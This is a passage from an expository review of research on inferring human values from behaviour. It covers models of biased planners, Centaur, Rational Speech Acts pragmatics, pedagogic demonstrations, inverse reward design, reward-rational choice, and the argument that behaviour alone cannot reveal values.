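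The model of Jacob et al. estimates both an agent's goals and how much computation the agent puts into a decision. In its maze test, simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead for exits of unknown value. The model predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered the search depths almost perfectly. Jacob et al. therefore suggest that the remaining errors come from the inferred rewards, although some must come from the randomness in the agents' choices. If they are right, the model learned the agents' search depths better than their rewards, even though the agents planned exactly as it assumed.

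The advantage of Jacob et al.'s model nearly disappeared with human data. In a game in which one player describes a colour for another to identify, the model's accuracy was 84.0%, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version, when the researchers grouped players by skill. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, its accuracy was 82.7%, against 83.5%. In chess it predicted 44.17% of moves, against 43.77% for a rival model that varies how far players depart from their habitual moves. For chess, the researchers took the players' goal as known and learned the value of positions separately, from about six million moves, before they estimated anyone's computation budget.

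Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study what people overlook. In their model, a driver forms a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it, and then plans perfectly within that picture. The probability of choosing a picture C in situation s is

P(C|s) ∝ exp(V(s,C) − |C| + Σ λᵢφᵢ)

V(s,C) is how well the driver would actually do with a plan based on C, and |C| is the number of objects in C, which represents mental effort. Each φᵢ counts the objects of one kind, such as ice patches, and λᵢ is the driver's bias towards noticing them (if positive) or ignoring them (if negative). In a simple driving game, a driver with a λ of −10 for ice drives over the first patch but avoids the second, while one with a λ of −100 drives over both and may slide into a parked car.

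Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and estimated their biases from 125 trips each. They recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but those about parked cars less accurately. A driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, so even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars usually has reason to notice them. An observer may therefore learn least about a bias from behaviour when acting on that bias would bring the largest penalty.

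They also tested whether IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice by assuming that the driver likes ice. They gave the IRL program the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount rate. Its best model of the driver moved erratically and sometimes missed the goal. It also mostly used one of two ice patches that the original driver had used about equally. This is evidence that an observer can't always explain a bias as an unusual preference, at least if the rewards have a fairly simple form.

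The method also worked in ten traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings, where it estimated three biases from 80 trips, or about 12 minutes of driving, per simulated driver. But a trained program drove the car in these scenes, and the researchers knew its rewards and left inferring rewards and biases together to future work. In effect, they carried out the first step of the known-rewards algorithm, using a list of possible biases they had drawn up beforehand.

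Some situations reveal a person's limits better than others. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) looks for the most revealing ones in a planning game. Before choosing a path through a branching tree, the player can click on places in the tree to uncover their rewards, losing one point per click. From the clicks, an observer infers how many steps ahead the player looks and how many uncovered rewards they remember. The researchers choose the tree that should, on average, most reduce the observer's uncertainty about these two numbers.

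Each simulated player had one of six combinations of foresight and memory. A tree two levels deep identified the combination correctly one time in six, which is no better than guessing, while a tree five levels deep did so 88% of the time. Dubey and colleagues also report that the smallest tree identifies the simplest type of player perfectly, but always guessing that type would give the same result, and would also be right one time in six overall. Their method doesn't infer values, since the game fixes what each point on the tree is worth. It could still help with the known-rewards approach, which depends on finding tasks that show how people plan.

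### Centaur

The largest attempt to learn human decision-making from data does not separate the planner from the reward. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, into ordinary text. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each participant's next choice, and called the resulting model Centaur.

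Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the actual choices of participants it had not seen, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the specific tasks (both are geometric means, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods). It did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It could also still predict choices when the tasks changed, such as when a gambling game had three options instead of the two in the most similar training experiments.

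Centaur reproduces people's weaknesses as well as their successes. In one well-known task, some people plan ahead, others repeat whatever was just rewarded, and many do a bit of both. Centaur's simulated players show the same mixture, yet *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for this kind of planning. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, which could in principle fit data that had nothing to do with human beings. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's answers in economic games much better than an artificial agent's (64% against 35%), but it had learned from human data, so this result doesn't rule out that the same training would work on other data.

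An observer could still try to use Centaur as a planner by describing several possible goals in the instructions and seeing which description made a person's choices most probable. This would work only if Centaur's predictions depended strongly on the goal, and there is some evidence that they don't. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, and Centaur still generally beat the psychologists' models. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. Burr, an outside commentator quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, notes that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and that Centaur did best with its instructions intact. The goal therefore has some influence, but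 an observer can't tell a habit from a preference just by knowing what people tend to do next.

The data may be more useful for value learning than the model is. In many of the experiments, such as the gambling games, the researchers set the rewards, as the known-rewards algorithm requires. If the participants cared about the points, researchers would know what they were trying to do without using lottery tickets to find out.

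Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to help describe a bias in a form that people can read and check. In an experiment where participants chose between two products using four experts' ratings, they asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. A weighted average of the two rules fitted the data as well as Centaur did. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system that uses a language model to write such rules directly as programs. GeCCo matched or beat both Centaur and the best handcrafted models.

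This is close to the combination Shah and colleagues recommended, because researchers can use the data to identify a possible bias and then write it into a planner. But the rule for the two products describes only how people weigh the experts' opinions. The researchers assumed that the participants wanted the better product.

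## The case for treating human input as communication

Models of biased planners, whether hand-written or learned from data, describe someone who acts as if nobody were watching. But a person who gives a machine an instruction, demonstrates a task or writes a reward function usually wants the machine to understand what they mean. Several research groups have argued that the machine should therefore infer why the person chose this signal and not another. If a friend says that some of the apples are red, most listeners conclude that some are not, because a friend who meant "all" would have said so. The philosopher Paul Grice analysed such inferences in 1975, and linguists call their study pragmatics.

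Treating human input as communication is attractive for value learning because a smoker who wants to quit can say so. The approach still needs a model of human mistakes, because it assumes that people know what they want to convey and choose signals that more or less convey it.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned Grice's idea into a model that makes numerical predictions. It is now known as the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out as three layers of reasoning about an utterance u and a state of the world s:

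- The literal listener takes u at face value and rules out every state in which it is false: L₀(s|u) ∝ P(s) if u is true in s, and 0 otherwise.
- The speaker prefers utterances that lead the literal listener to the right state at little cost: S₁(u|s) ∝ exp(α(log L₀(s|u) − cost(u))).
- The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker: L₁(s|u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u|s).

The speaker follows the Boltzmann rule, and the pragmatic listener does inverse planning with words in place of actions.

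Suppose there are three objects on a table, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use one word to pick out one of them. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. One who hears "circle" is certain. With α = 1 and no difference in cost, the speaker therefore chooses words with these probabilities:

| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
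|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the entries in the first column. The blue square gets (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6, and the blue circle gets 0.4, because someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". The inference is mild because this speaker is only moderately careful. At α = 4, the square's probability rises to about 0.9. Prior knowledge can also cancel the inference: if the listener already thought the circle was one and a half times as likely a topic as the square, hearing "blue" would make the two equally likely.

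Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people to place bets. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and their average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98. Another group heard a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. To predict these bets, the researchers needed a prior, so they told a third group that the speaker had used an unknown word and asked which object it referred to. With that prior, the correlation was 0.99. Some of this agreement comes from cases in which the word fits only one object or doesn't fit at all. Without these predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was still 0.87.

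### Demonstrations meant to teach

People can also use actions as signals. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it. A cook who is alone prepares a chicken as efficiently as is safe. With a novice in the kitchen, the same cook may wash their hands thoroughly in full view to teach the novice that raw meat must not touch other food.

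In their model, an observer applies Bayesian IRL, on the assumption that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. A demonstrator who wants to teach chooses a path j according to what this observer would conclude from it:

P(j|R) ∝ P(observer infers R from j)^α

This is the RSA speaker's rule with paths in place of words and no penalty for effort. It favours examples that exclude the alternatives. A teacher who wants to explain even numbers could offer 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. Random draws from the even numbers would produce both sequences equally often, but a pupil who saw the first would probably conclude that "even" means "two".

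In one experiment, 59 people on Mechanical Turk moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some were showing a partner where the reward was, and others were only collecting it. For two of the goals, those showing a partner took the less ambiguous path in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. On the way to the third goal, they also swerved more often, which the model had not predicted.

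In the other experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People who knew that a learner would watch them visited a greater variety of safe tiles, and returned to places they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the rest. Going back is pointless for someone who only wants to reach the goal, but it shows a learner that the tiles are safe. Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe this kind of demonstration as an ordinary act with an added message, in which a pause or a repetition can have special meaning.

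Ho, Littman and their co-authors also gave the recorded paths to a standard IRL program, which assumes that demonstrators are just doing the task. The program inferred the values of the tiles more accurately from people who were showing the task than from people who were doing it. A machine can therefore benefit from teaching even if it has no model of teaching.

### Inverse reward design

A designer who writes a reward function is also telling a machine what to do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), from a Berkeley group that included Russell, argued that the machine should treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and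 penalises grass, but she doesn't think of lava. If the robot meets lava and follows her function literally, it may go straight across.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Alice's function a proxy reward. Their model of how she came to write it is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

The vectors w̃ and w\* contain the weights of the proxy and the true reward, and M̃ is the environment Alice had in mind. The features φ(ξ) of a path ξ include, for example, how many steps it takes on grass, and w\*·φ(ξ) is the true reward of the path. The average E is over the paths the robot would take in M̃ if it pursued the proxy, and β measures how good Alice is at design. Alice is therefore likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour she wants in the environment she had in mind.

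The formula does not cover other environments. M̃ contained no lava, so every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, and the proxy gives the robot no information about that weight beyond its prior. Suppose the prior makes −10, 0 and +10 equally probable for a square of lava. The mean is 0, so a robot that planned for the mean reward, as Bayesian IRL recommends, would drive across lava whenever that was the shortest way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst reward function among a sample of those it considers possible. The robot then treats lava as −10 and goes round it.

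An exact calculation requires comparing Alice's proxy with every other proxy she might have written, and solving a planning problem for each. One shortcut is to work out how the robot would behave under the proxy in M̃, pretend that an expert demonstrated this behaviour β times, and run maximum-entropy IRL on those demonstrations.

The researchers generated training maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps that were 5% lava, and counted how often the robot entered lava. A robot using inverse reward design and worst-case planning entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which one sensor mistook for the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors agreed on. It also avoided lava when it received only 50 raw measurements per square and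 no label for lava. It did less well when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for something else.

The researchers picked the proxies at random or set them by hand, without involving actual designers. The results therefore show that the robot's caution works, but not that people write reward functions the way the formula assumes. The caution also has a drawback, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, because the same robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They wanted future versions to ask the designer in such cases, and left systematic errors by designers to later work. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by allowing a separate proxy for each environment. The robot combines these proxies by assuming that each depends only on the true reward and its own environment.

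### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned these ideas into a recipe for interpreting many kinds of human input. The recipe has two ingredients. The first is the set of options C from which the person chose, whether or not anyone listed them. The second is a "grounding" ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can't be applied directly to a sentence or the press of a button. The person then follows the Boltzmann rule:

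P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

| Input | Options the person had | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on offer | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every path they could have shown | The path itself |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Stop here, or carry on |
| Instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
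| Proxy reward | Every reward they could have written | What the robot does with it in training |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still. But someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so, so the robot should conclude that they want it to go somewhere by a dry route. Jeon and colleagues note that their formula for instructions is equivalent to the RSA model, with the grounding as the literal listener and the robot as the pragmatic listener.

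A robot can learn about its owner's preferences from a single press of its off switch. Suppose it is about to cross a rug to reach a goal worth 1. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that the owner minds about the rug, in which case crossing it costs 3. Stopping is worth 0, and β = 1. An owner who minds will press the switch with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and one who doesn't will press it with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. After a press, the robot's probability that the owner minds rises to 0.77. If the owner doesn't press the switch, it falls to 0.14.

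The second inference is wrong if the owner was in another room and could not have pressed anything. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when the robot is mistaken about the options a person had. It classifies these mistakes and finds that they affect the inferred reward differently, and that some neither help nor harm on average.

The same form of formula gives the probability of every kind of input, so a robot can combine inputs by multiplying their probabilities. It can also choose which kind of input to ask for. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, but comparisons became the most informative once the robot only needed to refine its estimate. They add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. For example, an owner who hits the off switch when they could have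 nudged the robot's arm presumably thinks the situation is serious.

Multiplying the likelihoods of different inputs works badly when the inputs conflict because one of the models is wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may be trying to impress her friends, or she may mean what she says and give in to temptation. Every reward function makes either her words or her actions very improbable, so the product depends heavily on details of models that don't fit. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the machine should become less certain and keep considering reward functions that would lead to behaviour between what her words and her actions suggest. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones, an assistant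 should also consider flights that are intermediate in length and price, and check with her before it buys a ticket.

A well-chosen question can avoid some of this trouble. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) considers sophisticated agents, such as a dieter who foresees temptation and picks a restaurant with no desserts. She shows that a machine cannot recover what such people want before temptation strikes if it models them as free of temptation. It can recover this by having them compare whole menus, provided they foresee their temptations accurately. The number of questions needed grows roughly as the square of the number of items.

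### When the machine wrongly assumes teaching

A machine designed on the assumption that people are teaching it will misinterpret those who aren't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that is allowed on the pavement but has to learn whether it is allowed on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who only wants to get somewhere, takes the two routes equally often, while a "pedagogic" person always crosses the grass to show the robot that it can. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

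Let the robot begin with a probability of 0.5 that the grass is fine, and see someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes a literal person, lowers the probability to 1/3. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if that were fine. If the person was in fact literal, the robot may now be certain of something false. The average squared error of the robot's final probability, calculated from these assumptions, is:

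| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Pedagogic person | 0.06 | 0 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one because it is the best response to that person. With a literal robot, the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal one because teaching is by definition an improvement. With a literal person, the literal robot is the best response, so the pairing of a literal person with a pedagogic robot comes last.

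Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice, which follows if a designer wants to limit the damage in the worst case. But the proof doesn't show that the literal robot is better on average, because it compares different people as well as different robots, and a designer can choose only the robot. In the table, the pedagogic robot does 0.08 worse than the literal robot with literal people and 0.06 better with pedagogic people, so it does better on average if more than 60% of people are pedagogic.

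The evidence from real people is more damaging to the pedagogic robot than the proof is. Milli and Dragan took the paths from the coloured-tile experiment and had both robots guess the true reward function from eight possibilities. As expected, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were just doing the task. But even with people who were trying to teach, it guessed slightly less accurately than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. Its model of teaching came from the psychologists who had run the experiment, and they had tuned it to the same data.

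One reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so in the way the model assumes. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real people must differ from the model in other ways too.

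The pedagogic robot's guesses about people's rewards did not improve when it was given a mixed model of people, even though that model predicted their paths far better. To show how this can happen, Milli and Dragan constructed a small dataset in which one model makes people's behaviour four times as probable as another does, but gives a lower probability to their true rewards (0.125 against 0.148; the paper misprints the second figure). The example depends on a prior that treats two reward functions as equally common when one is twice as common in the data. With the right prior, the model that predicts behaviour better also infers rewards better. The example is still a fair warning, because nobody who builds a robot for real people knows the right prior.

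Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach. The earlier result with the standard IRL program supports their suggestion.

### Instructions and actions together

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, apply the communicative view to people who act and speak at the same time. Their system, CLIPS, helps a person in a grid of locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. If the person asks for "the red key" and there are three, a literal assistant may fetch any of them. CLIPS works out which one the person needs as follows:

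1. For each gem, it plans how the person and the assistant could reach it together, with Boltzmann noise.
2. It assumes that the person follows their half of the plan, and that anything they say mentions a few important steps from it.
3. A language model estimates how probable the person's exact words are as a way of expressing those steps.
4. Bayes' rule combines the words and the person's movements into a probability for each gem, and the assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

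In the third step the language model only scores the wording, while the planner supplies the reasoning about goals. The assistant also has to leave its own behaviour out of the evidence. Otherwise it might conclude, from the fact that it had not yet moved, that the person's goal requires no help.

The researchers wrote 30 problems for this grid and had 100 people judge 15 each. Precision is the share of the assistant's chosen actions that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct actions it chose.

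| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Inverse planning from words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Inverse planning from actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal reading, carried out efficiently | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

CLIPS's inferences about goals correlated with the average human judgment at 0.93, and its choices of help correlated at 0.96. It was also tested in a simulated household, where the person might lay three plates and ask for "the forks and knives". Using both words and actions, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

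These results show that context helps a great deal when the person cooperates in the way the model assumes. They don't answer Milli and Dragan's objection, because the researchers scripted the person's initial actions and words, then simulated the rest of the person's behaviour from a joint plan. The comparison with GPT-4V, a 2023 model, is dated, and GPT-4V was given only a still image of the final position. CLIPS evaluates every possible goal in turn, which is feasible with four gems but not with many more, and it can't ask for clarification.

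### Language models as listeners

Language models receive more instructions than any earlier kind of machine, and most of these models have no separate layers for literal and implied meaning. *PragReST* (2026) cites several studies in which language models struggle with implied meaning, and tries to train them to reason about it. It generates problems and teaches models to consider what the speaker could have said instead, the comparison at the centre of the RSA model.

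Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether models can also stop inferring what a speaker left unsaid when the speaker's omissions are unreliable. This is Milli and Dragan's problem applied to conversation. The models built structures from coloured blocks for two simulated speakers. Pragmatic Pia left out a colour or a number only when it matched the previous structure. Literal Lisa left them out carelessly, and in eight of her twelve incomplete instructions the natural guess was wrong. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker meant.

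Three models from 2025 drew the natural inference without any training for the task. GPT 5.1 did so 98% of the time with Pia, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%. When asked to rate their confidence, the models gave lower ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, so they had detected the difference.

In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question deducted 5. The answers were always correct, so asking was worth 5 points, while a guess with probability p of being right was worth 20p − 10 on average. A builder should therefore ask whenever p is below 0.75. Guessing earned 10 points with Pia but lost 3.3 on average with Lisa, so the best policy was to guess with Pia and ask Lisa. The models did not follow this policy. Some asked too many questions with both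 speakers, and others guessed even when they were unsure.

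## The case that behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Every method described so far needs a mistake model, which somebody has to write, assume or train. Some researchers argue that more data will never remove this need. In their view, a person's behaviour doesn't show which parts of it are mistakes, so anyone who infers values from it has already decided what counts as a mistake.

### The easy goal inference problem

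Christiano made this argument in a 2015 essay, which Shah later included in a series on value learning. He liked the idea of a machine that watches its users, infers their preferences and helps them. But he thought it relied on an optimistic assumption, that people are imperfect rational agents whose real values an observer can extract. To isolate that assumption, he imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open. He thought it would be very hard to solve even when the person was making simple decisions in a toy universe.

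The table would include speech, since that is behaviour too. An observer could look up how often a smoker lights a cigarette after dinner, and what he answers when a friend asks whether he wants to quit. If the two conflict, the table does not show which of them is the mistake.

Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person would only allow a machine to imitate that person. Any improvement on human behaviour has to come from a model of the person's mistakes, so he calls this model "the main affair". The usual training methods can't produce it because they reward accurate prediction, and a model can predict a mistake perfectly without identifying it as a mistake. The network that Shah and colleagues trained without assumptions predicted behaviour best and earned almost no reward. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to yield good predictors of human behaviour, and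 Centaur is some evidence that he was right.

He also doubted that a model of human imperfections would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. His best guess was that if the human brain optimises anything, it is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values. He thought cognitive science might one day solve the problem, but was more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

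*Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models*, by the pseudonymous writer orthonormal (2017), describes an agent whose choices do not come from a single ranking of the possible outcomes. The agent has three rankings. It takes an option if at least two of them favour it, and otherwise picks at random. If the rankings are X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, the agent chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each time by two votes to one. orthonormal suggests a more modest test for such cases: if all three rankings put X above Y, a machine should not bring about Y when it could bring about X.

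Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people act almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He contrasts these with designing a city or running a company. Later work supports the driving example. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers applied IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

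### Planner-reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann gave the argument a mathematical form. They assumed, as Christiano did, an observer who already knows the person's whole policy π. The observer looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π, and any such pair (p, R) is "compatible" with the behaviour.

Take Fred, the smoker who wants to quit, and reduce his life to two situations. At home, where there are cigarettes in a drawer, he smokes. At work, where he would have to ask a colleague for one, he abstains. At least four pairs produce this policy:

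| Pair | Rewards at home (smoke, abstain) | Rewards at work (smoke, abstain) | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Take the action with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Take the action with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Smoke at home and abstain at work, whatever the rewards |
| Weak-willed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Smoke if cigarettes are within reach; otherwise take the higher reward |

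Most people who know Fred would choose the weak-willed pair, in which he would rather not smoke in either place. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the other three "degenerate". But all four predict the same behaviour, so watching Fred for longer can't favour one over another.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can always define a planner that ignores the rewards and returns the policy. Fred's behaviour is therefore compatible with any reward function. The paper treats this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

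The theorem resembles other "no free lunch" results in computer science. One of these, by Everitt and colleagues, shows how badly a machine can do when it doesn't know the reward function. Suppose it must hand Fred either a cigarette or a nicotine patch, and he values one at 1 and the other at −1. A machine that always hands over the patch loses nothing, compared with the best choice, if he wants the patch, and 2 if he wants the cigarette. One that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in either case. A policy's losses under a reward function and under its negative always add up to the gap between the best and worst possible results, so for any policy there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of that gap.

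This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found. Some of the ambiguity they found is harmless, since doubling all rewards doesn't change which action is best. Observing a rational agent in other environments can remove much of the rest. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two environments are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant, if the environments differ sufficiently. But that proof assumes the planner is known. An observer who doesn't know Fred's planner and watches him in a hundred new situations only gets a longer policy, and can extend the degenerate pairs to cover it.

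### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Scientists can usually fit several theories to the same data, and they prefer the simplest. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so the same preference might rule them out. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann use a pair's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for everything Fred does is a million bits long. Any compatible pair must be nearly that long, because applying its planner to its rewards produces the policy, and the instruction to do so takes only a few bits. The rational pair can be written as the policy plus two short instructions, one to reward whatever the policy does and one to choose the action with the highest reward. If these instructions add a hundred bits, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the rational one. The anti-rational and indifferent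 pairs are about as short as the rational pair.

A separate problem is that, for any compatible pair, one can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back. The new pair produces the same behaviour and is again just a few bits more complex. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a weak-willed Fred who wants to quit from one who wants to smoke everywhere and plans as if he wanted the opposite.

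Armstrong and Mindermann prove both points for "reasonable" programming languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take only short programs. They need this condition because program length depends on the language, and someone could design one in which the right pair has a one-letter name. Ordinary languages meet the condition, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

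They also conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments rather than a proof, that the pair most people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner has to include how large each bias is in each situation. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, both between and within cultures, and the order of questions can change how they assess their own values. A pair based on such judgments contains information about whoever made them as well as about Fred. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple recipe for a very long time without finding one.

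If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong pairs. In the standard version of this preference, each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, so a thousand extra bits would make the right pair 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than a degenerate one. If the conjecture is false, the right pair is still no simpler than its own negative, so simplicity isn't enough in either case.

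The conjecture would be least likely to hold if brains kept goals and planning in separate parts. The shortest program for Fred's behaviour might then contain his goals as a distinct piece, and pointing to them would take few extra bits. orthonormal finds some hope in the assumption that human thinking is divided roughly this way.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. The rational pair is slow, because it has to run the whole policy once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider penalising running time, and sketch a proof that the result still holds. The indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy, and the others run nearly as fast if the planner can read the code of the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would admit mixtures, such as a pair that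 is indifferent in half of all situations and rational in the rest.

### Known rewards and the presumption of competence

One reply is the known-rewards approach, which researchers have also used with real people. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which the researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This assumption let them infer what players believed about how serve direction affected their chances, and they attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. Milli used a similar idea on Twitter, with millions of users. People click and reply for many reasons, including anger, so she trusted only one signal, the request not to see an item. A model used this signal to learn how much the other actions reveal about what users value.

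Economists often fix the reward of only one action in each situation, such as by assuming that a reader who gives up on a serial novel gets zero reward. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If the assumed reward is wrong, a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people would do in new circumstances.

In each of these cases a researcher assumed what the tennis players wanted, which button to believe or what giving up was worth, so the sceptics are right in principle. The approach may still work in practice if the assumption is as safe as the one about tennis. It is harder to know how far the results extend, since a person may plan quite differently when choosing a career than when serving for a match.

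Other researchers assume that people are fairly competent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators. The researchers set a limit on how far from optimal each demonstrator may be, find the reward functions that fit each one's behaviour within that limit, and keep only those that fit every demonstrator. This can rule out reward functions under which the demonstrators would be doing terribly, but the researchers choose the limits rather than inferring them from the behaviour.

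A commenter on *Reward learning summary*, a list of Armstrong's conclusions from 2017, proposed a more general version called an evolutionary prior. It scores each planner by the average reward it would earn if given a random reward function, and treats high-scoring planners as more probable. Fred's anti-rational planner would score very badly, and his indifferent planner would score poorly because it does the same thing whatever the rewards. But the rational planner would score highest, and it fits Fred's behaviour perfectly if he enjoys smoking at home. An observer who used only this prior would therefore interpret every lapse as deliberate. A preference for simple reward functions would count against this explanation, because rewards that match every quirk of a person's behaviour are as complex as the behaviour. The observer would then have to decide how to weigh competence against simplicity.

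### Evidence from inside the head and from other people

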